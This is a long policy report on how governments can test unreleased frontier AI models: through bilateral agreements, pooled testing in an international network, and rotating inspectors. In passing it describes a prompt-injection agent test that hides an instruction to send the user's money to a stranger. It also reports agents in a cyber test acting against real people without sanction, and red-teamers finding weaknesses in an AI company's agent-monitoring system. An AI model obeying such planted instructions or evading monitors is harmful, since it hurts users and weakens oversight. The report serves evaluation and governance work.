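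### What other governments have signed

Most of the other published agreements cover research, methods or commerce:

| Government | Developer and date | Subject | Testing of unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Anthropic, October 2025 | Exchange of evaluation methods | Not mentioned |
| Japan | OpenAI, October 2025 | AI tools for civil servants | No |
| Japan | OpenAI, May 2026 | Evaluation, benchmarks, cybersecurity | Not mentioned |
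| Australia | Anthropic, April 2026 | Technical exchanges, research, economic data | Not mentioned |
| South Korea | OpenAI, June 2026 | Evaluation methods, Korean-language tests | Not mentioned |
| South Korea | Anthropic, June 2026 | Korean-language safety tests, cyber threats | Not mentioned |
| Singapore | OpenAI, May 2026 | Applied AI, training, investment | No |
| Singapore | Google, May 2026 | Deployment, with some safety benchmarks | Not mentioned |
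| Singapore | Microsoft, June 2026 | Ways to test frontier models | To be explored |

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) describes an exchange of information on how companies evaluate their models, and its *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026) describes an exchange of views, with some attention to particular industries. Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency to Cooperate with OpenAI* (2025) covers a separate deal between OpenAI and the Digital Agency on software for officials.

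A company's description of an agreement can differ from the signed text, as it did in Australia. The memorandum published by the Australian Government (2026) provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with its safety institute and has no legal effect. According to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), Anthropic said it would also take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The memorandum allows a separate arrangement for these, but Australia could not cite the memorandum if Anthropic did not take part.

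South Korea offers the best check on what such agreements deliver. OpenAI's memorandum with the Korean institute was its fourth with a national institute, after the United States, Britain and Japan (Bernama's *S. Korea Becomes 4th Country to Forge AI Security Alliance With OpenAI* (2026)). In the same week, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would work with the institute on testing models in Korean. In August, the ministry told Money Today that the institute had evaluated 42 models, none of them before release. South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving a model early. Both memorandums were only two months old at the time.

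Singapore has signed with more developers, mostly for purposes other than testing models. Its digital ministry, MDDI, valued OpenAI's commitment at more than S$300 million, and Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment* lists teacher training and engineering help for companies alongside the safety work. The Microsoft memorandum comes closest to testing. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) reported that the two sides will explore ways to access frontier models for safety and security tests.

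A government can also use a restricted model without examining it. Global News (2026) reported that in June Canada joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding security flaws with Mythos. This gave Canadian officials access to a model that the public could not use, so that they could scan their own systems.

### How the host state's access differs

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Those access terms are more explicit than anything in the three British memoranda. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute (now called CAISI), added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

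By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, that evaluators from across the government may take part, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. AISI has also tested models with their safeguards disabled. But only the US government, not a developer, can admit a foreign institute to a classified American test.

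CAISI's legal position is weak. Its agreements are voluntary, and Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) pointed out in May that no law establishes the centre. Its strength comes from being part of the Commerce Department, which also contains the bureau that sent Anthropic the export order in June. A developer that refuses CAISI has to consider what the rest of the department might do, while one that refuses AISI risks losing a useful tester and some goodwill.

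The host state can also change the terms. CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan.

### Agreements between governments

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum between their AI safety institutes on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also planned to share information across their work, subject to national laws, regulations and contracts.

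Confidentiality terms in a developer's contract can stop one institute from telling the other what it found. The summary does not include an American promise to let Britain test unreleased models, so the White House request of September 2026 did not break any term in the summary.

A later agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, did not fill the gap. Its passage on the two institutes provides for work on measurement and standards, a better understanding of advanced models and staff exchanges. Britain may have obtained some assurance when the US government reversed its policy in October, but neither government has published one.

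Other institutes have made similar agreements among themselves. Australia has a May agreement with Britain (Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026)) and a memorandum with Canada. *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (Khan, 2026) reported another in July, between Canada and South Korea. These agreements can help a new institute learn to test models, but no party can give another access to an American model.

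### Clauses worth negotiating

A government that signs now can ask for terms that the British memoranda lack. It should put these terms in a binding contract if the developer will accept one, and otherwise in a written protocol that both sides follow.

The test window should be long enough for testers to repeat their results. Two successes in ten attempts, as in the British network test, are consistent with a true success rate of about 3 to 56 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). Eight successes in 40 attempts would narrow the range to roughly 9 to 36 per cent. The EU code's 20 business days is a reasonable request, counted from the day testers can log in. Developers will object that delay loses them sales. Simultaneous testing would partly address this objection, because a 30-day US review followed by 20 business days of foreign testing takes about 58 days, while running both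 at once takes 30. But the host state would have to agree, and in September it wanted to test first.

A contract should also name the version of the model. When the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September, neither the Commission nor Anthropic said which configuration of Mythos the agency had, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a harmless result is due to the model or its filters. The institute should ask for the version that customers will get, one with reduced safeguards, and notice whenever either changes. It could also ask for whatever version CAISI receives. The developer might be unable to promise that, but if it refuses, the institute will at least know that its results may not be comparable with the American ones.

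If a developer can veto publication, the public can't tell whether an institute's silence means a clean result or a suppressed one. But developers have good reason to withhold some details, such as a working method of defeating a safeguard. A workable clause would let them remove narrow trade secrets and delay the release of such details until they have fixed the flaw, but not change the conclusions. It needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which the institute can publish. Even with permission, governments have published little. South Korea's ministry told Money Today that published government evaluations of commercial models were very rare, and cited its own institute's results for Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao.

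An institute needs the developer's separate permission to share test results with third governments, because a promise between institutes may not be enough, as the US-UK summary's reference to contracts shows. The developer could approve a list of governments in advance and let them see the scores and main findings, while the institute that found the prompts that defeated its safeguards keeps those prompts to itself. The developer will probably want a ban on using the results to fine it. An ally with a regulator might have to accept that ban or not receive the results.

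Anthropic gave AISI no explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1, according to NDTV Profit. A notice clause would require the developer to say in writing which models it is withholding, who made the decision and when it will review that decision. The developer could promise to give AISI seven days' warning if the decision is its own, and to tell AISI within a day if a government orders it to withhold a model, unless the law forbids telling AISI.

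The hardest clause to negotiate covers what the developer does if the host state objects. No company will promise to disobey its own government. A developer might agree to suspend only the access that a government order requires it to, ask officials to put informal requests in writing, and apply for an export licence on the institute's behalf. It could also keep the institute's test records and restart access automatically once the objection ends, adding back the lost days. Automatic restart might have shortened ENISA's 72-day wait for Mythos 5. Developers would probably most resist having to ask for written requests, because officials who ask informally often want no record.

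### The number of agreements

If ten governments each sign with five developers, they need 50 agreements. If every agreement includes a test of each new model, there are 50 test windows when each developer releases one model. If the governments act as a group, they need only five agreements with developers and five test windows.

In the first case, each developer would face ten windows of 20 business days each. Running them one after another would take 200 business days, or about 40 weeks, and no company would hold back a product for that long. A developer could run them all at once, but its staff would then have to support ten teams and answer many of the same questions ten times. More likely, it would accept two or three governments and turn the others away. The Logic reported in 2024 that leading AI firms were pressing institutes to collaborate so that the firms would not have to submit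 to all of them.

Governments that act as a group also need agreements with each other. Ten governments could sign a single common agreement, but if every pair signs a separate memorandum, as Australia has done with Britain and Canada, they need 45 (10 × 9 ÷ 2). The five agreements with developers bring the total back to 50. The number of test windows still falls from 50 to five, which saves developers more work than signing fewer agreements does.

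### Is this a good way to get access?

Bilateral agreements are quick to sign. In May 2026, South Korea's ministry had recently asked OpenAI to partner with its safety institute, and OpenAI had agreed to consider it (The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*). They signed in June. But Digital Today noted that the two sides still had to settle the specific tasks and the schedule, so access did not quickly follow.

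Bilateral agreements can also give a government deeper access than it would probably get as part of a larger group. A developer that has worked with the same testers for years knows how they handle secrets, and can show them things it would not show ten governments. According to Isaac and Larter, Google DeepMind's research partnership with AISI includes sharing proprietary models, data and ideas, and joint work on monitoring a model's reasoning.

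Good testers offer the developer something in return, because they may find a dangerous flaw before customers or attackers do. This gives an institute bargaining power that a memorandum cannot. Germany has drawn this lesson for its own institute, which its National Security Council approved in July 2026 and which the industry group Bitkom says is explicitly modelled on Britain's. Bitkom wants the institute to pay salaries outside the standard public scale so that its staff can deal with developers as equals, The Decoder reported. Interest groups also want to keep it separate from regulators so that developers will trust it, according to LawAI.

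One objection is that this system rewards countries that already have strong institutes. Britain tests models before release, while South Korea, which has done 42 evaluations, has to wait until launch. Defenders can reply that one expert team finds more problems than ten inexperienced ones and can share its findings. That argument works for risks that are the same everywhere, such as a model's ability to break into a network. It works less well for safeguards that work in English but fail in Korean, because a British team has little reason to look for those failures. South Korea's two memoranda with American developers both cover that kind of test, so the two countries may be able to divide the work sensibly if the Korean testers get the model early enough.

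Critics also point out that access depends on the developer's goodwill, and the troubles after Bletchley support them. Britain later got much better access without passing a law, which suggests that goodwill can last when both sides benefit. But a developer's interests can change faster than a government can build an alternative. A law requiring access would make governments less dependent on the company, though not on the host state.

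The most serious worry is that developers choose their own examiners. A company can favour an institute that is discreet or lenient, and an institute that fears losing access may soften its findings without being asked. The British memoranda also combine testing with commerce. Under the one with Google DeepMind, the same department discusses both AI products for public services and access for AISI with the company. The memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in procurement. This addresses the formal conflict of interest, but a minister could still be reluctant to embarrass an investor.

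AISI has reported major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, which partly answers this concern. But outsiders still can't see which models a developer refused to submit, or which findings were never published. A government could largely fix this by publishing a list of the tests it requested, received and completed. Britain has ruled that out for now by refusing to give a "running commentary" on the models it tests.

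### How well would these agreements survive a withdrawal?

The published agreements contain no provisions on notice. The clauses described above would help when a developer acts on its own or follows an informal request. Under an order like the one in June, access could end within hours, so the clauses would mostly provide an explanation.

The host state would also lose little, since Washington has promised nothing and few Americans would notice. A short American commitment with a notice period would fit naturally in the 2024 memorandum, because both governments already accept that their institutes should cooperate.

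Bilateral agreements are strongest in their lasting benefits, because working closely with developers gives an institute experienced staff and detailed records of earlier models. Those records would be more useful if the institute had the right to keep them, publish them and share them with allies.

Some governments hope to protect themselves by dealing with several companies. After the June order, Singapore's ministry told parliament that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access to frontier AI, and that it would maintain partnerships with multiple providers (MDDI (2026)). This guards against one developer changing its mind, but much less against restrictions by the host state, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are all American.

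## Testing together through the network of safety institutes

Governments can also pool their testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has run three joint exercises since 2024. As far as the published record shows, it has practised only on models that were already public, so its members have not yet needed a developer and the host state to agree to pooled testing.

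### Ten members and no treaty

The Network grew out of a statement of intent that governments released at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its members held their first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November that year, according to EOC's *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The United States hosted the meeting and became the first chair, as DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reported.

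The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. France has its own seat alongside the EU's, but Germany does not. In June 2026 Germany and the United Kingdom agreed to cooperate directly on research, testing and standards, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*.

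The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it met in San Diego, took a new name without the word "safety", and made the science of measuring AI its main purpose. Britain became the coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

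The Network isn't based on a treaty. It can't require a developer to supply a model or a member to share its findings, and the coordinator has no authority over the other institutes. Turning the Network into an agency would require creating those powers.

### The three joint exercises

| Exercise | Leaders | Models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, and performance in 14 languages |
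| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in 10 languages, cyber tasks |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Unnamed, some open-weight and some closed | Agents in 9 languages, cyber tasks |

In the first exercise, three institutes ran the same public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, on the same open model. They knew the maths and reading benchmarks were probably too easy for it, but wanted to practise working together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

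On the maths benchmark, each institute showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but Singapore measured 89.9 per cent, against 94.8 in Britain and 96.4 in the United States. The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that the scores differed because their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and because they allowed the model different amounts of space to reason. After the teams corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

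The gap was larger on the reading benchmark, where the model scored 73.3 in Britain and 82.7 in the United States, but this time nobody had made a mistake. The American team had let the model reason before answering and had spent longer refining the instructions. A government that received only one score would need to know whether it was closer to what the model does with plain instructions, like the British score, or to what it can do with help, like the American one.

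For the second exercise, members agreed on settings for the cyber tests in advance and used Inspect, the British testing software, which shortened the review afterwards. Britain ran 13,000 prompts from a French cyber benchmark ten times each. In the other half, members translated 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and another AI model graded the answers. The grades looked similar across languages, but reviewers who spoke those languages found discrepancies in several, especially Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The reviewers also disagreed with each other about borderline answers, and some languages had few reviewers.

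The third exercise tested agents. In one kind of task, an agent received a harmless job, such as reading a file, and the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the highest pass rate in any language was about 57 per cent for the larger, closed model and 35 per cent for the smaller, open one. In the earlier exercise, which used conversations, the highest rates reached about 99 per cent.

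Those figures make agents look more dangerous than the test can show. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that an agent also failed if it refused the innocent job or, in some tasks, if it could not use the software tools. Part of the failure rate therefore reflects excessive caution or poor tool use. The grading was also uncertain, because the two AI models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases and were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages.

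In the cyber tests, faults in the simulated computers affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the success rates may be too low. Doubling the amount of text that a model could produce on each attempt led to almost no extra successes, though the institutes warn that more capable models might benefit more from a higher limit.

### Unreleased models and the missing member

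The first two exercises used open-weight models that anyone could download. In the third, the institutes withheld the models' names. But Seah and colleagues cite the developers' statements about each model's language support, which suggests that the closed models were already on the market too.

American involvement shrank after the first exercise. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) leaves the United States off its list of participants in the second exercise, but the Network's own report credits it with input and analysis on the cyber tests, so its absence from a list is weak evidence that it took no part. The United States very probably did not take part in the third exercise. The British and Australian accounts and the full report all omit it, and the British account assigns tasks to the other nine members. None of these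 documents explains why, and CAISI was hosting the members again in San Diego five months later.

The AI Security Institute's posts up to 26 October 2026 include no fourth exercise. The members had turned to written guidance.

### The 2026 guidance

At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science presented its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Several of its rules would have prevented the confusion of November 2024. Under these rules, evaluators should grade every model's answers the same way, though they may vary the instructions to find out the most a model can do. They should also keep the full logs, together with the version of the model and of the testing code.

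Another rule deals with the extra effort the American team put into the reading benchmark. An institute that refines its instructions on the same questions it later uses for its reported score will overstate the model's ability. The document suggests refining on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and keeping the rest unseen for the final score.

The document covers only tests that a computer can grade, and mostly tests of capability. It leaves out the tests governments most want before a release: attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, assessments by subject experts and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. The Network plans to work on agents next.

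Its members have also begun to discuss what to share. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian paper which argues that evaluators should publish their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous test questions and details of jailbreaks. That would settle what the public sees, but institutes that pool their work also need a rule for what they show each other, because the November 2024 teams found their error only by exchanging the logs.

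### What two institutes did with unreleased models

Britain and the United States have gone further than the Network as a whole. In late 2024, AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, now CAISI) tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, with the developers' consent.

The institutes ran what they called "separate but complementary tests" of Claude's skills in biology, cyber and software development, and of its safeguards. They gave Anthropic their findings before the launch on 22 October and published a summary four weeks later, in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time the two had shared results of parallel tests before a release. In December the institutes repeated the process for o1,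 without the safeguard tests. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that this time the US institute brought in specialists from the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies.

The cyber results show why a second tester is useful. Each institute compared the new model with the best of several existing ones:

| New model | US score | Best existing model, US test | UK score | Best existing model, UK test |
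|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

The two institutes disagreed both times about whether the new model was better. The American test had 40 public challenges, while the British figures cover only the "apprentice" level of a suite of 47 challenges, most of them private. Some of the disagreement is probably chance. In the American test of Claude, the new model solved 13 challenges and the comparison model solved 14. If the 40 challenges are a random sample of such problems, a score of 13 out of 40, or 32.5 per cent, has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A combined test of 80 challenges would reduce that to about 10. The type of challenge also mattered, since all of o1's additional successes in the American test involved cryptography. A third government that had seen only one institute's results would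 have misjudged how confident to be in them.

Each institute kept control of its own findings. The British institute declined to publish its biology results for either model, while the American institute published its results. Neither summary mentions whether the institutes exchanged raw transcripts.

The written basis for this cooperation is vague. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes the April 2024 memorandum as an agreement to "share model access", among other things, but the minister's statement to the UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), does not mention shared access.

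The two institutes were still testing together in July 2026, after the June export order, though on a model that the US government had no reason to protect. They assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and published preliminary results a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 stages of the simulated company network on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

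### Three ways to pool an unreleased model

The Network has not announced any arrangement for testing unreleased models. Three are possible, and members would have to settle the same practical questions for each:

| | One institute tests for all | Members divide the risk areas | Members share a test site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the model | The developer, with a login for one institute | The developer, with a login for each testing institute | The developer, connected to the site, or the site itself if it receives a copy |
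| Who sees raw results | The testing institute, and others if the contract allows | Each institute for its own area | Everyone with permission to work at the site |
| Who pays | The testing institute, unless others contribute | Each institute for its own area | All members, through a common budget |
| Who decides on publication | The testing institute, within its contract | Each institute for its own findings | The members, by a rule they agree in advance |

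Having one institute test for everyone is the easiest arrangement to start. Britain did this on a small scale in June 2024, when AISI tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed its results to the American institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic's account of the test. There is demand for more of this kind of testing. After AISI tested the first Mythos model in April 2026, Britain's technology secretary said many other countries wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

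Other members could contribute to a test that AISI runs. South Korea, for example, could send AISI a set of Korean prompts before the test begins. AISI could run them and return the answers for Korean reviewers to grade, so the reviewers would not need direct access to the model. The developer would deal with one team whose working practices it knows. But the other members would have to trust that team's methods, which they could not check from a score alone. A second institute should at least regrade a sample of the logs, and the developer would have to permit this in its contract with the testing institute.

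If members divide the risk areas, no institute needs expertise in all of them. Members split the cyber part of the third exercise in roughly this way. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests, and five members, including Canada, Kenya and South Korea, analysed the transcripts. For an unreleased model, the members could assign two institutes to each of the four areas in the 2024 Claude test. Eight of the ten members would then take part, a second institute would check every finding, and all the work could fit into one window of 20 business days.

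The developer would have to support eight teams at once, which is close to the burden that pooling is supposed to remove. Dangerous abilities also span more than one area. In the Claude test, the model did better on biology questions when the American team gave it specialised software, so a biology team needs people who can build agents. Somebody must also combine the findings into one judgement before the release date, and the Network has no office with that job.

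A shared test site, either a building or a secure online platform, would be the best way to make results consistent, because every institute would use the same machines, software and settings. It would also take the most negotiation. Members would need a common budget, a single standard for vetting staff and an agreement about who is responsible for accidents. AISI disclosed one such accident in 2026, when it reported that agents in a routine cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The site's location would not protect it from restrictions imposed by the host state. The June order, for example, covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad.

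Whichever arrangement they choose, the ten institutes can share their methods and software freely, but each should keep some of its test questions private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built for government use and keeps private. Max Fenkell, the company's head of government relations, said that models learn tests that circulate widely.

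### Free riding and unequal skill

If AISI tests a model and nine other governments read the results, those nine have less reason to pay for their own institutes. Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States does, so it would probably end up as the main tester.

Britain loses almost nothing by adding another reader, though, and the other members can give it things it lacks. British testers are unlikely to notice that a safeguard fails in Telugu or that an automatic grader misreads Farsi. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and worked on the Kiswahili tests. The Network could give detailed results only to members that supply reviewers, translations or tests, and a summary to the rest.

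The more serious danger is dependence on one tester. In September, neither AISI nor any other foreign institute had access to Mythos 5.1. A pool built around AISI would have left all its other foreign members without results at the same time. Paying for a second capable institute would look wasteful in a normal year, but very sensible in a year when the main tester has no access to an important model.

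Not every member could be that second institute. In May 2026 the Australian Department of Industry said Australia's institute was still being set up, and for the joint exercises Australia drew on researchers from five outside organisations. An inexperienced team may report that a model can't do something when better instructions would have shown that it can, and in a pool every member would receive that false reassurance. Even the experienced British and American teams got scores nine points apart on the reading benchmark solely because their instructions differed.

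Pairing a new institute with a strong one would reduce the risk, but the strong team would spend part of a short test window teaching. It makes more sense to train on open-weight models, as the Network already does, and to have new members start by analysing transcripts when an unreleased model arrives. But they would remain junior partners for some time, and their governments may lose interest in paying.

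### The host state's seat

The United States is a member of the Network and can also end the other members' access. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for US interests there. Other members presumably pursue their own interests too, but none of them can stop an American developer from sharing a model.

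Excluding the United States would remove a source of expertise and leave its veto in place, because it can refuse consent to tests of an unreleased American model whether or not it has a seat. The other nine members ran an exercise without the Americans in July 2025, but that exercise needed no special permission from Washington. A critic could reasonably argue that, with a seat, the Americans would learn which capabilities worry their allies, slow down decisions they disliked and perhaps block publication. But CAISI's presence could also help, because its staff can tell the rest of the government what the foreign testers are doing and why. Both joint tests of unreleased models had the American institute as a partner.

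The members can limit what the host state can do with its seat by letting each institute decide whether to publish its own findings, as in 2024. The host state could then withhold only its own findings, whereas it could suppress any finding if publication required everyone's agreement. Each institute should also decide whether to keep its results, so that no member can demand that another delete them. American officials could still classify CAISI's share of the work, so the other institutes should plan tests that make sense without it.

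The European Commission's membership creates a different problem, because results shared with the whole Network also reach a regulator. Some developers would probably insist that the Commission receive less than the other members or promise not to use the results in enforcement. Either condition would be awkward for an institution with a legal duty to enforce.

### What the members keep after access ends

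Pooling would not give the members any more notice of a withdrawal, because the Network doesn't oblige the United States to warn anyone. An order like June's would stop every foreign institute at the same time. With a narrower request, Washington may cut off one institute while others with their own logins continue, but if one institute tests for all, cancelling its login ends the work for the whole group.

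The host state would have somewhat more to lose by withdrawing than under a bilateral agreement, because it would annoy nine members instead of one and give up tests in languages that its own staff can't easily check. That probably wouldn't be enough to stop it. The White House's request to hold models back from AISI became public only two months after the joint work on Kimi K3.

Members would benefit most from keeping their own copies of the results, because the host state can't take them back once several governments have them. Full logs are much more useful than scores, since they let an institute regrade old answers when its methods improve, find errors that the first team missed and compare the next model on equal terms. Developers will object, because the logs may contain dangerous answers and working jailbreaks. As a compromise, two members in different countries could keep the full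 logs, while the others receive the scores, the settings and a written account of the main findings.

The members would also keep their translated prompts, their software and their experience of working together, none of which requires American consent. They could still test open-weight models, which trail the closed ones by some months on cyber tasks, and so follow the general direction of the risk while they wait. They would not know what the newest closed model could do. But if access returned for only a few days, they could start immediately with tests they had already tried and agreed how to grade.

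## Sending rotating international inspectors to developers

Under pooled testing, testers work outside the company and see only what the developer lets them see. Rotating inspectors would work inside the company, where they could question staff as well as test models. No group of governments is publicly known to have placed such a team with an AI developer. Governments designing an inspection scheme can borrow rules from nuclear, chemical and missile inspections. They can also learn how AI companies treat outsiders working on site from the private evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit in autumn 2026.

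### Nominating, vetting and refusing inspectors

Each participating government would nominate a few specialists in fields such as machine learning, network security or biology. A small joint office would check their skills and financial interests and keep the roster. In September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers proposed minimum conditions for private evaluators, and most of these conditions also suit government inspectors. An evaluator should have no other significant business with the developers and take no payment that depends on its findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each government would vet its own nominees for security, and the host state would almost certainly repeat the check.

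The host state could then refuse individual inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had such a rule for half a century. Under its model safeguards agreement of 1972, known as INFCIRC/153, the agency sends a state each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to reply. If the state objects, then or at any later time, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the agency's director general can take the matter to its governing board. Under the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, an inspector counts as approved unless the state rejects him or her within three months.

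The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also lets states refuse inspectors, but a state that has received notice of an inspection may not remove any listed inspector from that team. It therefore can't wait to see who is coming and then reject a particular inspector.

A state can do a lot of damage by refusing inspectors in ways its agreement allows. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several IAEA inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that Iran had effectively removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country, including experts in uranium enrichment. Other inspectors carried on, but Iran had removed the people most likely to notice something odd. Grossi protested publicly, and a year later Iran had still not reversed the decision.

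A host state could do the same to an AI inspectorate by refusing, for example, every inspector who knows how to find hidden behaviour in a model. Three rules would make this harder to do quietly. A replacement should have the same speciality as the person refused, the outgoing inspector should stay until the replacement starts work, and the joint office should publish the number of refusals by speciality. None of these rules would stop a government that is willing to cancel visas.

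Developers will also want a say in who inspects them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI reviews and approves each person the non-profit research lab sends into the company, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If developers and the host state both have an unlimited veto, the remaining inspectors may be those least likely to cause either of them trouble. It would be better to let the developer object on those three grounds and leave the decision to the joint office.

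### Assignment and time on site

The joint office would assign inspectors to developers, so no company could pick its own. It could allow only one inspector of each nationality at a developer at a time and bar inspectors from inspecting companies where they have worked or applied for a job.

Six months is a reasonable starting point for the length of each inspector's stay, and is longer than the four months that Apollo Research's team will spend at OpenAI. Private evaluators have found real problems in less time. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had discovered several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March also found some. But these testers had a narrow task and came from organisations that had studied such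 systems for years. An official who must first learn how a company trains its models, stores its records and handles incidents will need longer.

### What inspectors may see and copy

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for letting foreign inspectors into sites that hold secrets. Any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection, and it must do so within 12 hours.

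In return, the inspected state may use "managed access", which lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. The inspection itself lasts at most 84 hours unless the parties agree to extend it.

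As of 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. States have practised them, but nobody knows how well managed access would work when the inspected government is hiding something.

The convention's list of measures would have to change for AI. Inspectors at a chemical plant lose little when the computers are covered, because they came to look for chemicals. At an AI developer, the computers hold nearly everything the inspectors came to see, so managed access would have to work inside the systems. Inspectors could run a query over a training dataset and get back a count of the documents about nerve agents without reading the data. They could choose 200 of the developer's internal test runs at random from a complete list and read those transcripts in full. If the developer refused to show a piece of code, it would have to offer another way to answer the inspectors' question,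 such as an experiment that they design and watch.

A quota could limit the burden of inspections on developers. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, gave each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. AI inspectors might similarly get a fixed number of requests a year for material that the developer normally keeps confidential. The developer would know the maximum disruption in advance, and the inspectors would have to save their requests for serious questions.

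Inspectors should copy very little. They would write their notes on company machines, and files would leave only after a joint check for trade secrets and dangerous details. The model weights would stay where they are.

### Reporting, and what happened in Iraq

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors write a factual report, and the inspected state may add comments but can't change the findings. An AI inspectorate could adopt the same rule. The joint office would send every report to all participating governments on the same day, so that no government learned the findings early from its own citizen on the team.

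The history of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows why that last provision matters. The Security Council created the commission in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. Governments lent it most of its experts and often kept paying them. In early 1999 American newspapers reported, citing US officials, that American intelligence officers had worked undercover on the inspection teams. According to The Washington Post, they had also used the commission's equipment, without the commission's knowledge, to listen to Iraqi military communications.

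The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so the disclosures did not cause their departure. But the disclosures seemed to confirm Iraq's long-standing accusation of spying and helped to end the commission. UN inspectors did not return until November 2002. The Security Council required the new body's staff to be international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government.

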